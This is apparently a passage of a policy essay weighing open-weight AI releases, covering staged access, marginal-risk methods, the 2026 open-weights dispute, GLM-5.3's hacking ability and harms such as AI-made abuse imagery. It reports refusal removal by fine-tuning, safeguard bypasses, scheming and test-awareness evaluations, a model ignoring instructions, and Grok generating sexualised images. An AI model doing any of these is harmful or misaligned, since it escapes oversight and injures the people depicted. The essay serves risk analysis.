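The essay calls Stable Diffusion a "copycat", which is a little unfair. Stability AI named DALL·E 2 as an influence, but the model was based mainly on latent diffusion, a method that researchers in Munich and at the company Runway had published in December 2021, before DALL·E 2 appeared. Keeping DALL·E 2 secret would probably have delayed an open image model by less than the essay implies.

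### Three principles and the replies to them

Casper and colleagues want developers to follow three principles:

- **Scope the function.** Build the model for a limited purpose, in a way that users cannot easily undo. A model for drawing scientific diagrams doesn't need to train on every picture on the internet.
- **Limit access.** Consider every route to the model, including published details that let others rebuild it, because the easiest route determines how accessible the technology really is.
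- **Weigh all the costs and benefits.** Set out the foreseeable harms, including harms from copies, and explain why the benefits are greater.

Casper and colleagues thought that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed the third test, since the only basic social benefit they could see was entertainment. Commenters found this judgment much too hasty. One compared it to rejecting film in the 1910s because governments could use it for propaganda. Another said that voyeurs use cameras but nobody regulates cameras for that reason, and thought image models could be very useful in teaching. Casper and colleagues replied that film had obvious educational uses from the start, and that their main complaint was about companies that release models without making any case for doing so. They accepted that a model for teaching might be worthwhile, but wanted developers to train it on a narrower set of pictures.

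A second dispute was about whether restraint by one company achieves anything. A commenter argued that if OpenAI held back, somebody else would go ahead, and that stopping everyone would require intrusive control of the internet. The reply was that Casper and colleagues did not want any bans. They agreed that such image generators were probably inevitable, but thought that regulators and safety researchers would have had more time if the generators had arrived later.

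The same commenter asked how many people were being harmed, and whether the number was more like a hundred a year. Casper and colleagues cited a count of about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019, before any of these models existed. That figure counts fakes rather than victims, and it doesn't show how many more an open model would add. Another reader, after a week with Stable Diffusion, thought Photoshop was still quicker for making a realistic fake. Casper and colleagues answered that new tools could fine-tune the model on three to five pictures of a person and that the software was improving fast. They were right about the direction of change, judging by the trade in nudification apps that governments have since had to fight.

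Somebody else suggested regulating how models are used, as countries do with gene editing, and making it a crime to create sexual fakes. Casper and colleagues had no objection in principle, but thought the technical means of enforcing such rules were too weak. They would delay releasing more powerful models until those means improved.

The readers were right that the essay undervalued image models. The principle about access is harder to answer, because a developer that studies only its own users will miss most of the effects of its release.

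### How much time staging buys

A developer's stages protect people only until an equivalent model is available from somewhere else. Let *D* be the time from announcement until the developer publishes the weights, *R* the time until somebody else publishes an equivalent, and *L* the time until a leak. The public then lacks such weights for

*T* = min(*D*, *R*, *L*).

For GPT-2, *D* was nearly nine months and *R* about six, so the last two months or so of waiting gained very little. OpenAI never published DALL·E 2's weights, but *R* was just over four months. After that, a determined user had an alternative, though the controls on DALL·E 2 kept some value because a casual user may not bother to install anything.

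All three periods start at the announcement, because a public demonstration shows competitors that the work is worth funding. Howard thought that showing something can be done is usually harder than the engineering that follows. A developer can give defenders more time by granting them access before the announcement, though a secret shared with several hundred organisations may not last long.

Whether *T* is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, so a few months' head start is valuable in cybersecurity. Laws take longer. The American Take It Down Act came nearly three years after Stable Diffusion, and no plausible staged release would have lasted that long.

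### Thinking Machines and Inkling

In 2026 Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published that July, explains how it decided to release them and how it hopes to handle stronger models.

The company starts by asking whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Safety depends on what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easy it is to use, and what happens when somebody removes its safeguards. Readiness depends on whether organisations can fix their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and on whether researchers have built good defensive tools.

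Thinking Machines tested the Inkling models in three ways.

Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also asked directly for harmful content and gave the models tasks that used tools. Further tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Such pairs can reveal over-blocking as well as unsafe answers. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

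Four outside organisations then got early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage, and signs that the models could tell when they were being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully add to what people could already do with existing open models. Where the relevant comparison was of safeguards, the company says they found none that were meaningfully weaker.

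Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. This was the most relevant test for an open release, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The altered models did no better than comparable open ones.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It published both sets of weights at once, without any of the public stages it recommends for more dangerous models. This is consistent with its rule of choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each step, because the earlier steps have no purpose if the evidence already supports open weights.

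The evidence is hard to judge from outside because the account gives no scores, and "in line with" could mean slightly better or slightly worse. The company hardly had to answer its second question, because it could say that defenders already faced models at least as strong. A developer with the most capable model could not say that, and Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

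For those models it describes several stages, which need not all happen or end in open release:

- Defenders get to send requests to the model early, as trusted organisations did with Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune it on the company's servers, to build tools that find software flaws or detect misuse.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings. Much of what people know about how easily refusals break comes from researchers who had the weights of open models.
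- The public gets monitored access, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls come off.

Fine-tuning on the company's servers is a sensible middle step. It gives users much of what they want from open weights, and the company can still watch for misuse and close accounts. It is riskier than ordinary hosted access because a customer can try to train the safeguards away. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage.

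The rule about the most open option depends largely on what counts as enough evidence. One company might publish because its tests found nothing alarming, while another with the same results might wait for proof that defenders were ready. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet settled what should justify each step, how to treat uncertainty, what should cause a pause, or how to measure readiness. It promises a fuller framework that includes conditions for stopping. Until it publishes that framework, outsiders cannot check its decisions against a standard set beforehand, which was also a problem with the release of GPT-2.

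### Tiers for open-weight models

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that people outside the company set that standard. All three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research group that dated the proposal July 2025 and posted it as a paper in February 2026. Government bodies such as AISI would develop tests and risk thresholds with specialists in fields like biology and chemistry. Models found to be more dangerous would face stricter release conditions.

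Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health records with approved scientists. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

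Both proposals would widen access as evidence of safety builds up. But Thinking Machines would decide for itself when to do so, while Özcan and colleagues object to developers making that decision alone. Their shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, including fine-tuning it for malicious tasks. OpenAI then released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Meanwhile, people posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

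The tier for approved downloads has a serious weakness, which is that the weights can leak. When Stability AI tried something similar, the weights leaked within days. Meta's first Llama model also leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began sending it to researchers. Unlike a leaked health record, which harms the people it describes, a leaked model gives everyone the ability that the tier was meant to restrict. Sandboxes avoid this by keeping the weights on the server, though researchers lose some of the freedom that makes open weights attractive. That loss is probably worth accepting for a model above the danger threshold.

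Shared thresholds would also have to cover the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, and in late 2026 those are mostly Chinese. If Moonshot and Z.ai stayed outside the scheme, the companies inside it could delay a dangerous ability only until either published a model with it.

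## Releasing the weights openly

Advocates of open release think publishing the weights does more good than any restricted form of access, for safety as well as for business. They seldom treat it as the last stage of a cautious procedure. EleutherAI formed in 2020 because OpenAI had described its language model GPT-3 in a paper but kept the weights private. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had earlier dropped a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. In a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI explained why it planned to train a model like GPT-3 and give it away.

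### EleutherAI's argument

The first reason was that people who study how a model's internal activity produces its answers need the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted researchers with little money to study them before anyone built something worse.

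EleutherAI also thought that withholding such a model was futile. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was. OpenAI had expected a lead of six months at best, and EleutherAI could already name six similar projects at other organisations. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought these actors would get a model whatever OpenAI did.

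EleutherAI regarded restricted access as a distraction because troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already spreading disinformation. It also argued that a company could sell access to its model and claim credit for safety while giving up very little. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and wanted people to study attacks that use them and build defences.

The percentages are guesses, and the one about dangerous actors matters most. It is plausible for election interference, because a foreign intelligence service can do far more than a student and can pay for its own model. It is wrong for fake nudes, which many ordinary people make. It also doesn't account for people who are very dangerous but fairly poor, such as a small group that wants to start an epidemic. Withholding weights is most effective against such people, because they can't train a model themselves.

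The argument that withholding a model is futile because others will publish an equivalent has also changed. In 2021, volunteers with donated computers could hope to copy a leading model. Training one today costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so whether an equivalent is published depends on perhaps a dozen companies. Several of them do publish, which is why Uren (2026) could revive the argument in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren was responding to a warning about AI-assisted attacks from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren took it to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from people who would misuse them. But a delay can still be useful, as it was to the defenders who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

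EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model at the centre of this year's dispute, can build working exploits with 320 billion weights, less than twice as many as GPT-3. Size was a poor measure, but the reason for the limit still makes sense. A developer should not publish a model if it has no idea what the model can do.

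The group later helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering material about biological threats out of training data. This is consistent with its earlier position, because a developer can leave the most dangerous virology out of the training data and still publish the weights for anyone to examine.

### What people do with the weights

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, later made a broader case to a US Senate forum. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she said that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models, and that people could search the training data to see whether a model had copied their writing. Closed companies, she said, regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who probed their models' limits. She also described Minerva, a mathematics model that Google built in 2022 and never let mathematicians use. Academics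 who worked with Google on a successor lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, and a dozen academics at one workshop thanked the group for the work.

The research argument has held up well. Two teams needed the weights to show that retraining restores some of Evo 2's missing virology, and they published this result even though the model's developers might have preferred not to hear it. That doesn't prove everyone needs the weights, since a company could let vetted researchers work on its servers. But the company would then decide who counts as a researcher, and Biderman's examples are a good reason to worry about that.

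Control matters to companies as well as academics. A business that builds on a hosted model depends on the provider's prices, rules and survival. When the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's customers lost access to the model for more than two weeks, while anyone running a downloaded model could keep using it. Biderman adds that developers cannot know in advance what will be acceptable in every setting, so the people deploying a model should have enough information to decide for themselves.

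Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, considers the danger of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. If three companies own all the capable models, they can set the terms on which everyone else works, and a government can put pressure on all three. Open weights weaken this control, but the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so publishing them mainly gives power to other companies, universities and governments. That is still much better than leaving the models with three owners.

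Security teams have a more immediate interest in open weights, because attackers will use whatever model they can get and defenders want one that won't refuse to discuss an attack. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when closed models' filters blocked its questions about the break-in. But equal access may not help both sides equally. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated.

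### Measuring what a release adds

Whether these benefits justify a particular release depends on how much harm it adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess this marginal risk in six steps. Fake nudes illustrate them well:

1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would do what to whom. "A schoolboy uses a downloaded image model to undress a classmate's photograph" is specific enough to examine, and "deepfakes" is not.
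2. **Estimate the existing risk.** People made such pictures with Photoshop and face-swapping programs before image models existed, but it took more skill and time.
3. **List the existing defences.** These include criminal law, school discipline and websites' duty to take the picture down.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Compare what the boy can do with the new model with what he could already do using older software, other open models and hosted apps.
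5. **Judge how easily people can defend against the addition.** Email filters can adapt to better-written scams. There is no equivalent for a picture that thirty pupils have already seen.
6. **State the assumptions.** The answer might assume, for example, that no hosted app would make the same picture, and it changes if one does.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to check earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left some out. A typical study showed that a model could produce something harmful but didn't compare the model with a search engine or an older tool. They concluded that the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The evidence of marginal risk was stronger for fake intimate pictures, because open models had made them much easier to produce and defences were weak.

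Their conclusions on hacking are out of date, since no open model of 2024 could do what GLM-5.3 does. The method still works, because each new model needs a new comparison. It also improves arguments about whether a release is safe. Someone who thinks it is safe has to name an existing tool that is just as dangerous, and someone who disagrees has to say what the release would let an attacker do that was impossible before.

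Deciding whether to release the weights is harder when evidence about the risk is missing. An advocate of openness treats "no evidence of added risk" as permission to publish. A critic replies that the developer can't take the weights back if evidence of risk emerges later. Kapoor and colleagues' steps show where evidence is missing, but they don't determine who should bear the consequences of a wrong decision. It seems reasonable to publish a model that writes slightly better spam and watch for harm, but if a model might help someone cause a pandemic, the developer should first have positive evidence that it adds little risk.

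### Many small additions

The main weakness of the method is that the baseline moves. Suppose a company will publish a model only if doing so raises the number of successful attacks by less than 5%, and each new model raises it by 4% compared with the models already available. Every release passes. After *n* releases the number of attacks has grown by a factor of

(1 + 0.04)ⁿ,

and after fifteen releases it is 80% higher than at the start. No single company did anything that its own rule forbade.

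The developers of Beam and Inkling both justified publishing their models by comparing them with other open-weight models. Each comparison may have been fair, but the next developer can now compare its model with Beam and Inkling.

Competition makes this worse. If two companies are about to publish the weights of equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other's weights will be available within days. The public would be safer if neither published, but a marginal assessment leaves out that possibility because it takes the other company's behaviour as given.

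One partial remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2025, and report the total increase in risk since then. A company might find that its model adds 4% to this month's risk and that risk has risen 60% since the fixed date. A government could then see how fast the danger is growing, though it would be unfair to blame the latest company for the whole 60%. A public body that tests many companies' models, as AISI does, is better placed to track the total than any of the companies.

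### The letter of July 2026

The argument became a public dispute in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

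On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions. The signatories of the original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August, EleutherAI, Google and OpenAI had joined and the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

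The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, since somebody could break into them or they could fail in ways that nobody outside would notice. They ask the government to pay for computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not specify any ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish.

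Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about terrorists or thieves, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

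Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and second about misuse. The first danger hardly depends on whether the government publishes the weights. Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. Amodei thinks they would have to be worldwide to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

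Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control but not about defence. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get. Making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well, so giving both sides the same model would favour the attacker. This is a good objection to a general rule that openness helps defenders, and the letter contains no answer to it because its examples of defence come from software.

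Compulsory testing could still turn into a ban for some models, depending on what counts as passing. Suppose the test is whether a model can help make a pandemic virus after someone has removed its refusals. A company that keeps the weights could pass by pointing to its hosted filters, while one that publishes the same weights would fail no matter how much refusal training it added. Treating them differently may be justified because the risks differ, but it would prohibit open release above a certain level of ability. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that greater scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

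Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake.

| Participant | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells the chips that run downloaded models, and would lose sales under the chip controls Amodei wants |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computers on which customers run open models |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Hugging Face | Signed | Build or distribute open models |
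| Google and OpenAI | Signed a few days later | Earn most of their AI income from closed models, but have published smaller open ones |
| Anthropic | Declined to sign | Sells hosted access and competes with cheaper open models |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | Publish their weights | Gain users, investors and recruits, and have too few chips to serve everyone themselves |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to explain by self-interest alone. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI shared Anthropic's concerns about open models. Within days OpenAI had signed the letter, which left Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. These positions are compatible if OpenAI opposes a general ban but fears particular models,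 which is roughly what Amodei says Anthropic believes.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Perhaps Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how well it exploited them, since exploitation improved most over the previous version.

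Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, then published them under a licence with almost no conditions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai thought small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced tools too, rather than waiting for a closed company to select them. Z.ai had also added software to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Critics replied that such safeguards are hard to enforce on a downloaded copy.

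In Anthropic's report of 29 September, Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but accepted that it also helps defenders.

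Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so independent results carry more weight. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. In October, the security company Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. The two assessments support Anthropic's claim about the model's ability, though 3 of 13 is still well short of what an expert team could do.

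The bypass rates matter less than they seem to, because fine-tuning can remove even strong refusals. Strong refusals would mainly have slowed down people who use the model without modifying it.

Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, the most useful comparison is with what was available the day before GLM-5.3's release. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploitation, so it can't argue, as Beam's and Inkling's developers did, that similar weights were already public. A comparison with closed models is more favourable to Z.ai, since some were better at hacking, but those models had filters and their owners could close an attacker's account.

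Reactions didn't always follow people's interests. The programmer who writes jyn.dev noted that Anthropic had a financial reason to discourage the use of open models, but believed the company anyway. A cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, had already come out. The programmer thinks the industry should use the best models to repair its software while it can, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

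Nathan Lambert had taken the other side in early October, writing that an open version of Claude Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. The predictions of disaster were testable, and they seemed to be turning out wrong.

In what some people called "Black October", critical vulnerabilities were found in widely used software, including PHP, which runs much of the web, and the programming platform GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, largely stood by the argument, but Lambert admitted to being nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert expects an expensive period of repairs rather than a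 collapse. Interconnects AI, Lambert's publication, had signed the July letter, which makes the partial retreat more credible.

Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. To use it, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page before Firefox's makers fixed the flaw, which is a real obstacle, although fraudsters persuade people to click on links every day.

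Nobody can yet say how much of October's trouble came from open models. A disclosed vulnerability is not an attack, and often means that a defender found the flaw first. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The AI credited here includes closed models, which Anthropic's partners had used to find thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 existed. To attribute an attack to an open model, investigators would need to know which model the attacker used, and developers have no record of models run on private computers.

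### Harm that people have counted

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights comes from sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material online, examined one dark-web forum for its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*. Users had posted 20,254 AI-made images there in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The Foundation also found 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

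Open release probably made much of this possible. The Foundation found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make unlimited pictures offline, where no company could detect them. They also fine-tuned models on pictures of particular children, including known victims of past abuse. Casper and colleagues noted that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making this material.

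The counts are weaker evidence of scale. The 2023 figure covers one forum, and the rise in videos partly reflects better software of every kind and perhaps more searching by analysts. The counts also don't show what would have happened if Stability AI had kept its weights private. Other researchers were working on the same method, so an open image model would probably have appeared eventually, perhaps with better filtering. Nobody knows how many of the offenders would otherwise have looked for photographs of real abuse, or how many went on to commit more abuse because of the generated images.

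The effect of open release can be measured more directly for fake pornography of adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 image models on public sites that people had fine-tuned to imitate a specific, identifiable person. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. These models can exist only because somebody published the original weights, so they can be attributed to open release more clearly than a count of pictures can. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people were harmed, though, because many of the models imitated celebrities and some people who downloaded them presumably wanted an ordinary portrait.

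Hosted models can do the same damage when their owners allow it. In January 2026 users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These numbers aren't comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's, because "sexualised" is a much wider category than the foundation's. Grok was easier to use than any downloaded model, which helps explain the speed. After the public protested, Grok's owner restricted the feature for everyone, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion.

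### China's position

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government has more influence over future releases than any signatory of the July letter. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't settled on a policy. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in one of his four points and for security and control in the next. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. When Webster wrote this on 17 August, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but not yet published it.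 The government later let that release go ahead too.

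## Comparing the options on a worked example

Imagine a company with a new model that writes text and makes pictures. The model can draw convincing nudes of real people, and it knows a good deal of specialist virology. The company expects somebody else to publish an equivalent open model in two years. Until then it has four options:

- **Open, unfiltered:** publish the weights without filtering the training data.
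- **Open, filtered:** filter both subjects out of the training data, then publish the weights.
- **Staged:** keep the unfiltered model on its servers for a year, then publish the weights.
- **Hosted only:** keep the unfiltered model on its servers, behind hosted filters.

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the reasoning works, and nobody should use them to decide on a real release.

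### The formula

For each category of misuse,

added harm = *N* × *p* × *d* × *s*.

Here *N* is the number of would-be misusers with access, *p* is the chance that each succeeds despite the safeguards, *d* is the damage per success, and *s* is the share of misusers who could not have succeeded with an existing tool. Including *s* makes the product a measure of marginal risk. The company adds the value that legitimate users lose through over-blocking or lack of access, and looks for the option with the lowest total.

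Risk researchers use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage, then compares the result with the same estimate for a world without AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to hacking in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate the added harm at about $68 billion a year with public hosted access and $136 billion with open weights. The second figure is double the first only because they assumed that open weights double the harm, and they say they have no source for that assumption. They also leave out any help the model gives to defenders.

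The formula is crude in other ways. It counts one victim per successful misuser, but *Deepfakes on Demand* points out that each downloaded model can make unlimited pictures. It also treats *p* and *s* as unrelated, but people who can't use existing tools are probably less skilled and more likely to fail.

### Choosing the inputs

Many people want to make sexual images of real people, and the tools are already common. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that make people in photographs appear nude, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month and prices from about $1 a picture. The example therefore assumes that only 5% of misusers had no other tool. It values the harm to each victim at $10,000.

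For biological weapons, the example assumes that 100 people would try to start an epidemic during the two years, and that the open, unfiltered model would give each a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. A successful attempt would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. Specialist knowledge is scarce, so 80% of them could not have done it with an existing tool.

The one-in-a-million chance is the hardest number to defend. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with both language models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% with language models and 12% without.

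That is reassuring about mid-2025 models but less so about later ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Models also seem to help more with computer work than with bench work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet.

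A developer can run such a trial on its own model. Before releasing Beam, Reflection compared it with Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gave material help, but the trial was small, one result was a large outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

The example assumes that data filtering works much better for virology than for nudity, because a model can partly reconstruct nudity from other pictures. Hosted filters stop more misuse of both kinds, but a hosted service needs no installation and so attracts twice as many people who want nudes. In the staged option, DNA companies improve their screening during the first year, which cuts an attacker's chance of success by 60% once the weights are released.

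| Option | Category | *N* | *p* | *d* | *s* | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, unfiltered | Sexual images | 500,000 | 80% | $10,000 | 5% | $200 million |
| Open, unfiltered | Biological weapons | 100 | 1 in a million | $10 trillion | 80% | $800 million |
| Open, filtered | Sexual images | 500,000 | 50% | $10,000 | 5% | $125 million |
| Open, filtered | Biological weapons | 100 | 0.2 in a million | $10 trillion | 80% | $160 million |
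| Staged, hosted year | Sexual images | 500,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 5% | $5 million |
| Staged, open year | Sexual images | 250,000 | 80% | $10,000 | 5% | $100 million |
| Staged, hosted year | Biological weapons | 50 | 0.1 in a million | $10 trillion | 80% | $40 million |
| Staged, open year | Biological weapons | 50 | 0.4 in a million | $10 trillion | 80% | $160 million |
| Hosted only | Sexual images | 1,000,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 5% | $10 million |
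| Hosted only | Biological weapons | 100 | 0.1 in a million | $10 trillion | 80% | $80 million |

Legitimate users lose nothing if the company publishes the unfiltered weights. Filtering the data costs them $200 million: $150 million from lost biology and $50 million from worse pictures. Two years of hosted access cost them $500 million: $100 million from over-blocking and $400 million from not having the weights. The staged option costs them $250 million because its hosted period lasts one year instead of two.

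| Option | Added harm, sexual images | Added harm, biological weapons | Value lost to legitimate users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, unfiltered | $200 million | $800 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Open, filtered | $125 million | $160 million | $200 million | $485 million |
| Staged | $105 million | $200 million | $250 million | $555 million |
| Hosted only | $10 million | $80 million | $500 million | $590 million |

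Open release with filtered data comes out best, though not by much. Most of the benefit of filtering comes from the biology filter, which prevents $640 million of harm at a cost of $150 million. The nudity filter prevents $75 million at a cost of $50 million. The company would apply the same comparison to a third filter, such as one against imitating living artists. If that filter prevented $5 million of harm and cost users $30 million, it would not be worth adding, regardless of the benefits of the first two.

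Staging is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time. Without the better DNA screening, the staged total would be $795 million, exactly halfway between hosted only and open, unfiltered, because the model would simply spend a year as each. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish preparing before attackers get a substitute and before the public release:

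*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

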